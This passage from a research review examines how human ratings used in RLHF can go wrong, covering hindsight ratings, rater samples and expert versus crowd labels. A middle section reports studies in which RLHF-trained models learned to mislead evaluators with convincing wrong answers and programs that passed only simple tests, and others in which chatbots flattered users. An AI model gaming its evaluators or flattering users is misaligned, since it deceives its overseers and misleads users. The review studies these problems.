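where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, seeing 20 steps leaves a possible error of about 1.1, and seeing 50 leaves about 0.05. For a television, the wait is short. For career advice it may be years, and a simulation would have to fill the gap.

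Luck can also distort ratings made after the outcome is known, because a labeler may mark down good advice that turned out badly. This wasn't an issue in the shopping scenarios, where the item either had the feature or it didn't. With enough labels, errors due to luck average out, but the effect of a chatbot's exaggeration does not.

### Ratings in people's own lives

Evidence from everyday use is much thinner. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people for two weeks with a browser extension that collected ratings after a chatbot conversation and again when a seemingly related email appeared. Participants gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed 40 times, 32 of them downward (p = 0.045).

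This study had no randomization and no control group that rated again without a related event. One participant said the repeated surveys themselves had made her more critical of flattering answers. The changes may also come from very few people. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068, which is what the researchers' test gives when only four people change their ratings, all in the same direction.

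In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to endorse their actions or did not. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. They were also more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The version published in *Science* in 2026 has three experiments with 2,405 people and again finds less willingness to make amends.

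This result is about intentions rather than outcomes, and some of these people may have had nothing to apologize for. Still, it suggests a limit to what people can learn from hindsight. A buyer finds out that her television lacks 8K, but someone who never apologizes may never learn what an apology would have achieved, and may go on thinking the advice was good.

### Wrong answers that look right

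The earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), concerns correctness, which a labeler could in principle check on the spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. People judged whether the output was correct.

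The researchers hired 45 people on the freelance site Upwork to judge answers about the passages, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a trial round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programs, they kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python, who could run their own tests on the code. Evaluators had three minutes per passage question and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

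The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training on the same 250 questions per task. The researchers assigned questions to evaluators at random, never gave anyone the same question twice, and did not say which model had produced an output. They used two different reward models for the passages. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

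| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, people's verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

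Correctness barely improved in any of the three. For the model trained on general preferences, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points. In the first row, the evaluators ended up with an error rate of 58.5% on questions with two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Evaluators had not stopped trying, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The error rate rose for most evaluators (71%, 76% and 90% in the three setups), so a few gullible people did not produce the result. Tests that treated each person as a unit gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The last result is weak because it rests on ten students. If their average increase matched the overall 14 points, the 95% interval runs from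 about zero to 29 points.

The trained models' wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator thought of. One program passed four such tests but only 26.8% of the full set. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people much less often, so the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

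### A dispute about the training

Wen and colleagues said that the misleading behavior emerged from a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and disputed this. During training, the program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. Under these conditions, a model could learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to answer correctly.

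Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three setups, general preferences, with the full passages and a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but truncated the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the programming task, where they found less serious cuts, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions incomplete.

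*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original team's reply that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates real labelers, who have no time to check long documents. This fairly describes some labeling, but the original paper mentioned neither choice, and a developer who noticed that most training questions were unanswerable would surely fix them.

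The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect more than it weakens the claim about people's judgment. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and their findings don't explain why people who had the passage in front of them approved 70% of wrong answers. Their result suggests that a model is less likely to learn to persuade when it can earn the same reward by answering correctly.

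### Missing facts and missed mistakes

The two studies support different causal claims. Random assignment in the shop study shows that one chatbot left people worse off than another without making them less satisfied at the time. Ratings fell after people learned the outcome, which suggests that this knowledge changes the label, but that evidence is only a before-and-after comparison. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had the same knowledge whichever model they judged, and the random allocation of problems shows that the trained models' outputs were harder to judge. Neither study randomly assigned people to give immediate or delayed labels and then trained a model on each set, the comparison a developer would most like to see.

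The shoppers could not have known that the chatbot was lying, however long they thought about it. More time might have helped the evaluators, though, because they had the evidence and failed to use it.

### Would more time or expertise help?

The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, so someone who reads 240 words a minute would get through only about a fifth of one in the three minutes allowed. The correct answers in the dataset come from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can answer such questions when they have time to read. The error rates of 40% to 60% therefore probably exaggerate how badly careful labelers would do. The time limit explains less of the error in the programming task, where evaluators had some time left on average.

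But no one has randomized the time limit, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown. Removing time pressure from the training labels also wasn't enough by itself to keep a model from misleading evaluators. The reward model in the first row of the table learned from people who had no time limit, and the model trained with it misled evaluators about as much as the other model did.

The evaluators were not complete novices, and Wen and colleagues say they did not study how the results change with more or less capable people. Because the evaluators were screened, their error rates were probably lower than those of unselected people would have been. Specialists can also be drawn to polished answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small study of specialists at one institution, evaluators relied heavily on the answers' length, formality and number of citations.

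### Tools for checking

The programmers could run tests, but they mostly wrote simple ones, and the model had been rewarded in training for passing simple tests. The full set of about 34 tests per problem would have exposed every wrong program, because the researchers defined correctness as passing it. A tool is most useful when it checks something the model hasn't already been trained to satisfy. Critiques written by another AI are an alternative. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes included flaws that didn't exist.

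In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared this with consulting a single AI that argues for one answer, which might be wrong. The study used 507 people from Prolific, with different people for each procedure, and asked about unfamiliar science and technology. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who consulted a single AI.

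The improvement is uncertain. The debate group started below 50%, and if some of its members were guessing both times, its score would tend to rise toward 50% even if the debates didn't help. The percentages imply 92 people in that group and 80 in the other, which gives the final 9-point gap between them a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to 24 points. The debate group's final score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than chance. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined the answers of several people who had read debates and gave more weight to confident answers, though about a third of the combined answers were still wrong.

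## Do findings from students carry over to professional raters?

Of the 211 people who planned walks for Elfie, 81.4% were undergraduates and 15.3% were graduate students. Only seven (3.3%) were professionals of any kind. Shaheen and colleagues recruited about two-thirds through university pools, which give students course credit for participating, and the rest through online ads offering $5. Nearly everyone (97.2%) was affiliated with Arizona State University, and the average age was 20. The researchers discuss the simple grid and the drastic texts as limitations, but not the choice of participants.

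This is a convenience sample, meaning the researchers chose people who were easy to recruit. Most of the other experiments also used convenience samples, drawn from online panels. Participants in the delivery game, the tweet and emissions studies, the ultimatum game, the swapped-answer experiment and the shopping study came from Prolific or Mechanical Turk. Dsouza and Kovatchev's 33 labelers were all taking the same graduate course. The people Wen and colleagues hired on Upwork, where developers have also hired raters, were the closest to professional raters.

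Nobody appears to have published a replication of any of these experiments with professional raters, so the evidence on whether the findings carry over is indirect. It comes from other fields and from studies in which experts and crowdworkers labeled the same material.

### How developers choose raters

Ouyang and colleagues found their contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. The researchers labeled prompts and answers for sensitive content themselves, then checked how often each candidate agreed with them. They also checked agreement on rankings of answers, and asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) quotes the instruction sheet, which had labelers mark properties of each prompt, such as whether the user's intent was unclear or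 the user wanted a moral judgment.

According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic instead evaluated crowdworkers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the AI were, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. It did not select them for agreement over labels.

Screening for agreement removes people whose judgments differ from the developer's, so it shifts the average label and makes the remaining raters more alike. It may also favor people who are good at working out what the developer wants. Whether such screening is desirable depends on the labelers' role. Coyne argues that developers should choose labelers for agreement if they are extending the designers' judgment, for expertise if they are supplying evidence about difficult facts, and at random from the population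 if they have authority as its representatives. Students at one university would be a questionable choice for any of these roles.

Less is public about how developers collect preferences in 2026. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onward and judged the disclosure insufficient. They also concluded that how raters are selected and instructed falls short of survey research standards, for example in defining the population that raters are supposed to represent.

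Developers can hire experts. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 40 practicing lawyers through the data company Snorkel AI and valued their time at $125 an hour. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) paid crowdworkers £9 an hour to label restaurant reviews. A typical experiment on labelers is more like labeling restaurant reviews than like the lawyers' work.

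### An effect, its size and the average label

"Do the findings carry over?" can mean three things: whether professionals show the effect at all, whether the effect is the same size as in students, and whether the two groups give the same average labels. The table gives invented results for a text about slippery ground.

| | Choose detour, slippery text | Choose detour, stable text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
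| Students | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Professionals, if only the average differs | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| Professionals, if the effect is smaller | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Professionals, if there is no effect | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Finding an effect among professionals is enough to reject the assumption that raters' beliefs don't affect their labels. A developer who wants to adjust labels for a mistaken belief also needs to know the size of the effect. Predicting what a reward model will learn requires both the effect size and the average labels.

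Whether two effects are the same size depends on the scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rise from 40% to 70% corresponds to a change of 1.25 in the reward gap, while a rise from 55% to 85% corresponds to a change of 1.53. Two groups that shift by the same number of percentage points can therefore affect a reward model differently.

### Students and professionals in other experiments

The largest body of evidence concerns surveys. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) analyzes 27 experiments run both on nationally representative samples of Americans and on Mechanical Turk, with 101,745 responses in all. It compares treatment effects between the two samples within subgroups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party.

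Effects in the national samples and on Mechanical Turk differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons. That is 15%, about three times what chance would produce, so some of the differences are probably real. But the two never gave significant effects in opposite directions, and of the 156 subgroup effects that were significant in the national samples, 118 were also significant on Mechanical Turk.

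Coppock and colleagues think the samples gave similar results because most treatments had much the same effect on everyone. They warn that their comparison varied only the people and kept the treatments, outcomes and setting the same. Moving from a student experiment to a professional labeling job also changes the setting, and usually the task.

Their data also provide little evidence about expertise, since the closest trait they measured was education. Among people who had been to graduate school, effects in the national samples were about 0.72 times as large as on Mechanical Turk, but the interval runs from 0.28 to 1.15. Highly educated people outside Mechanical Turk may therefore respond less strongly to such treatments, or just as strongly.

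Results from students at a single university may hold for students elsewhere. The website PoliSciData summarizes an experiment about international crises in which students at different colleges responded similarly, except to information about a country's type of government. The effects of treatments that draw on specific background knowledge may therefore generalize less well than others, which is relevant to labelers' beliefs about how the world works.

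Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, gave a survey with real payments to three groups: almost all the undergraduates at a university, a representative sample of Americans, and Mechanical Turk workers. Correlations between behaviors were similar across the groups, but the non-students' answers were noisier.

The same change in average score produces a larger standardized effect in a group whose scores are less noisy. Suppose a text moves the average score by 10 in two groups, and the standard deviation is 10 in one and 15 in the other. Cohen's d is then 1.0 in the first group and 0.67 in the second. Raters who have passed a screening test probably give less noisy labels than volunteers do, so the Elfie experiment could produce a larger d among raters even if they changed their routes no more than the students did.

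In *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, Fréchette (2014) reviewed economics experiments on unusual participants, including children, the elderly, professionals and pigeons. He concluded that most treatment effects have the same direction across groups, and that the differences are almost all in size. *Testing a policy intervention in the lab* describes an experiment on distributive justice that found a similar treatment effect in students and non-students.

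Studies of professionals are less reassuring, particularly when the task resembles their work. *Experientia docet* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2008) compared professional soccer players with students in a game that has the same structure as a situation the players face on the field. The professionals played very close to the theoretical optimum, but the students did not. *Trading by Professional Traders* (Cipriani, De Filippis and Guarino, 2020) found that traders did not create the price bubbles seen in earlier experiments with students. *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment* (Potters and van Winden, 2000) found significant differences between students and working lobbyists.

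These are mostly differences in how people behave in a given game, not in how much a treatment changes their behavior. They are still a reason for caution, because someone who saw a bubble form among students would have been wrong to expect one among traders.

Fréchette adds that professionals sometimes behave as if they were at work when the experiment calls for something else. For example, a rater in a study of personal taste may give the answer her usual client would approve of. The researcher might then report a habit from her job as her own preference.

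### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

Few preference datasets allow a direct comparison between two kinds of labelers, because both kinds must have labeled the same answers and the dataset must record who gave each label. MultiPref allows this comparison for 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each labeled by two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups.

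He focused on the 2,885 pairs for which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, including cases where only one group called a tie, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other about half the time.

Chance could produce a figure as high as 9.2% even if expertise had no effect. Suppose there were no difference between the groups, and each person independently chose the better answer 80% of the time. The two people in a group would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Both groups would then be unanimous with probability 0.68² = 0.462, and unanimous for opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 = 0.051. They would therefore name opposite winners on 0.051/0.462, or 11%, of the unanimous pairs. Isolating the effect of expertise would require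 knowing how often two teams of crowdworkers contradict each other, which Jha does not report.

He does have other evidence that the groups differ. Three language models he used as judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the groups had been interchangeable, the models should have agreed equally often with both.

Jha got the same ranking of the dataset's six chatbots from either group's labels. He cautions against reading much into this, because the chatbots were fairly far apart. He estimates that with ten chatbots over the same range, switching groups would change at least one position in the ranking 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual pairs rather than rankings, so stable rankings do not show that it would learn the same thing from both groups.

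According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref counted people as experts if they had a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that all the labelers came from Prolific. MultiPref's comparison of experts with other labelers is therefore between more and less educated members of an online panel, not between a panel and a professional workforce.

*Style Over Substance* (2023), an older comparison, found a clearer difference between crowdworkers and experts. Crowdworkers gave short answers with several major factual errors almost the same score as short correct ones (955 and 963 on a scale like the one used to rate chess players). Experts were better at spotting the errors, but they also had a stronger preference for longer answers than crowdworkers did.

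### Students, crowdworkers and the difficulty of the task

Donhauser and colleagues had crowdworkers, students and an expert label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, then trained models on each set of labels. In an easy version of the task, labelers chose which aspects of the restaurant a sentence discussed and whether the opinion was positive or negative. In a harder version, they also marked the words that referred to each aspect.

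| Labels from | Model score, easy task | Model score, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

The scores are for a fine-tuned Llama model, and 100 means perfect agreement with the test labels. Who did the labeling hardly affected the scores on the easy task but affected them a good deal on the hard one. Choosing between two routes for Elfie resembles the easy task, while applying a long set of guidelines to a legal memo is closer to the hard one.

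The expert's advantage may come partly from shared labeling conventions. The expert had helped produce the original dataset and mostly reviewed its existing labels, accepting 1,333 and revising 92. People from the same field produced the test labels under the same detailed rules, so a model trained on the expert's labels could score well by learning those rules about which words to mark.

Two of the students misunderstood the guidelines and marked every aspect that a sentence did not mention as "neutral". Donhauser and colleagues then added a warning against this mistake to the crowdworkers' screen, so the students and crowdworkers worked under slightly different conditions. In a professional operation, a reviewer would probably catch such a mistake within days, whereas volunteers who take part once never hear about it.

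### Fifty-one lawyers

Yang and colleagues came closest to running a randomized labeling experiment with the kind of expert a developer might hire. Their 51 practicing lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Forty came from Snorkel AI, and the other 11 worked at two large American law firms and took part through the firms' pro bono programs.

The lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as analyzing a court order or drafting an email to a client. For each task, a language model had been instructed to write excellent, good and intermediate versions. Each lawyer alternated from task to task between comparing pairs of versions and scoring each version against a detailed list of criteria. The starting method and the order of the tasks were random.

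When lawyers compared two versions, they preferred the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. They scored that version higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, a gap of 12.7 percentage points (interval 6.7 to 18.6). Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring. The choice of method therefore affected the judgments of experienced professionals, though the gap was smallest among the most senior lawyers.

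One weakness of the design is that lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise. Those given a long list of criteria may have been quicker to decide that a task was outside theirs. If so, different lawyers would have judged a given task under each method. The result also depends on the particular criteria, which other lawyers had written in advance.

Experienced lawyers also disagreed with one another. A lawyer's preference matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although they were usually judging different versions written to the same level of quality. The better versions also tended to be longer. The researchers had lawyers judge 300 more pairs with the length difference reversed, and estimated that about two-thirds of the original preference for better work was associated with length. This may be partly reasonable in law, since thorough work takes up more space,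 but the lawyers spent a median of under two minutes on each comparison and may also have taken shortcuts.

No students or crowdworkers judged the same legal work, so the study can't show whether lawyers rely on length less than those groups do. It does show that a randomized comparison is feasible with people whose time is expensive. The researchers valued the lawyers' 242 hours at about $48,500.

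### Who the raters are

Average labels can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to skill. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in points on the scale.

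The researchers then tuned language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models tuned on ratings from liberals scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models tuned on ratings from conservatives. Models tuned on ratings from white and Black participants differed by 4.7 points on the same measure, and models tuned on ratings from women and men differed by 3.4 points on toxicity.

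"Better" here means that another language model scored the results higher. Its judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but they may still reflect some groups' ideas of emotional awareness more than others'. Each participant also saw only five of 1,761 answers, so the groups rated partly different material. The study is stronger evidence that the makeup of the workforce affects the trained model than that any group gives better feedback.

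However, demographics predict an individual's ratings poorly. Agreement on toxicity was low within each group (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44). Even if a developer matched the demographics of a student sample to those of its raters, the two groups would still differ in training, incentives and much else.

### Which effects should shrink, and which should grow?

Professional raters differ from volunteers in several ways, and these differences can push the same effect in opposite directions. Some predictions about professional raters are more plausible than others, but all are uncertain until tested.

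In the delivery game, training moved people's labels toward partial return. Professional raters receive longer instructions and repeated feedback, so a developer could probably move their labels at least as far. Rewording the question alone should affect their labels less, because their guidelines already explain what "better" means.

Screen layout could affect professional raters more or less than students, because quality checks make shortcuts riskier while payment per item makes them more attractive. Fatigue seems likely to be worse for professionals, since they may work all day and people in the larger tweet experiment labeled at most 50 tweets each.

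A rater who has watched an agent thousands of times should be less influenced by one video of a crash. Her experience would protect her less whenever the developer released a new version of the agent, because what she had learned about the old one would be out of date and might even mislead her.

Subject experts should also be harder to mislead about their own field. An experienced truck driver won't easily believe that wet leaves are safe to brake on. Outside their field, raters have good reason to accept whatever the developer tells them. The texts about slippery ground could therefore affect raters as much as they did students, although some raters might follow instructions they don't believe.

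The wish to please whoever runs the task is probably stronger among raters than among volunteers, because their income depends on it.

Professional raters have written criteria and practice, which should make their repeated judgments more consistent than the 68% found among Prolific participants after three days. Part of that improvement would come from following the guidelines, so it would not necessarily show that raters have stable preferences of their own. In experiments that swap answers, professionals who judge hundreds of pairs a week may remember each choice less well than participants who judge 20.

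Expertise should help most when raters can see the mistake in the answer, which the shoppers could not. Both the lawyers and the 2023 experts tended to prefer longer answers, so length probably remains a problem whoever does the labeling.

### Reweighting by prior experience

Researchers sometimes adjust a result from one group to predict what they would find in another. In the Elfie experiment, 70.7% of participants had no familiarity with AI or reinforcement learning, which leaves about 62 people who had some. Suppose the slippery text raised the share of detours by 30 percentage points among unfamiliar participants and by 15 among familiar ones. These effects are invented. The average effect in the sample would be

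0.707 × 30 + 0.293 × 15 = 25.6 points

If 90% of a developer's raters are familiar with AI, the predicted effect for them is

0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 15 = 16.5 points

The adjustment makes the estimate less precise because it puts 90% of the weight on 62 people. With one choice per person and shares near 50%, the 95% interval for the sample average runs from about 12 to 39 points. The interval for the adjusted effect runs from about −6 to 39 points, which includes zero, so the raters might not respond to the text at all.

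The calculation also assumes that a student who has taken a course on AI responds like a professional rater who knows AI from work. But raters may also have learned to follow written guidelines closely or to distrust them, and familiarity with AI doesn't capture this difference. Their true effect might be 40 points in the first case and 5 in the second.

Adding occupation to the adjustment would not help much. The sample contains only seven professionals, spread over two texts and two landscapes, and nothing indicates that any of them had worked as a rater. If a group is absent from the sample, weighting cannot produce an estimate for it, so researchers have to either assume that it resembles a group they observed or recruit people from it.

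### Participants who ask a chatbot

Online participants may not be doing the labeling themselves. Donhauser and colleagues told participants not to use outside help, but acknowledge that some students or crowdworkers may still have used language models or given part of the work to someone else.

Participants who let a chatbot choose for them can make the measured effect smaller or larger. Suppose a text changes people's choices by 30 percentage points, and 20% of participants use a chatbot without showing it the text. The measured effect falls to 0.8 × 30 = 24 points. But if those participants paste in the text along with the question, the chatbot may follow it more closely than a person would. If its choices shift by 80 points, the measured effect rises to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 points. Chatbot answers also tend to resemble each other, so 20 participants who use the same chatbot provide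 less information than 20 who choose for themselves.

The danger that participants will hand their work to a chatbot varies with the task. Dragging points on Elfie's map is hard to delegate, and clicking on the better of two video clips takes less time than asking for help. Written explanations are much easier to delegate. The shopping study removed people who didn't explain their ratings in two reasonable sentences, but a chatbot could easily write those sentences. In the experiment with swapped answers, a participant could have pasted the text on the screen into a chatbot and asked for a justification, and the response would have looked like a person defending a choice she never made.

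AI-written responses could also make it harder to compare crowdworkers with experts. If some of MultiPref's crowdworkers consulted a chatbot, that might help explain why Jha's three language models agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts. Jha suggests another possible explanation, that the models learned crowdworkers' tastes because developers train such models largely on crowdworkers' preferences, but he had no data to test this.

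Professional raters are also tempted to delegate their work, particularly if they are paid by the item, but an employer can at least make them work inside a monitored tool. Researchers who use online panels can record pasted text and switches between browser tabs, and can compare results from tasks that are easy to delegate with results from tasks that are hard to delegate.

### A trial inside a labeling operation

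The most direct way to find out how professional raters respond is to run experiments in their workplace. Google has shown that research can fit into a live rating queue. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a pilot in which a language model labeled a random sample of 2,700 items over 30 days. The same items went through the usual human process, and the model's labels did not affect the outcome. In a separate pilot, human raters saw keywords that explained the model's label, and the time they took did not change significantly.

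Neither pilot tested an assumption about preferences, but a developer could adapt the approach. Suppose raters are comparing clips of a delivery robot. The developer randomly assigns half the raters to read the robot's measured failure rate on narrow paths, and the other half to read the usual guidelines. All the raters then label the same 50 test pairs, mixed into a normal week's work. The developer waits some days before asking them, in a short survey, how often they expect the robot to fail, so that the question can't influence the test labels.

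The developer should keep labels from the test pairs out of the production data until it has analyzed them. It should also review its usual quality checks, because if a supervisor compares test labels with answers written before the experiment, raters who use the new information will lose points and soon learn to ignore it.

The number of raters affects precision much more than the number of labels per rater. With 100 raters in each group, 50 pairs each and a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person, the estimated effect has a margin of error of about 4.8 percentage points. Raising this to 200 pairs each only reduces the margin to about 4.5. With 40 raters in total, the number Ouyang and colleagues hired, the margin for 50 pairs each is about 10.6 points. A small developer could detect only a large effect, unless it pooled results with other developers.

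Raters also talk to each other. If they share a chat channel, those who saw the failure rate will tell those who were not supposed to see it, and the two groups will become more alike. The developer could assign whole teams instead of individuals, but then it would need many teams. Raters also depend on the company for their income, so they may not feel free to decline. Someone other than their manager should ask for their consent, and their test labels should not affect their pay.

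To find out whether students respond as professional raters do, the developer would have to include students in the trial. Two hundred students could read the same two sets of instructions and label the same 50 pairs during the same week. The difference between the effects on students and raters would have a margin of error of about 6.7 points, larger than the margin for either effect alone. If the effects were 20 points and 15 points, the trial would show that both groups respond to the information, but not which group responds more.
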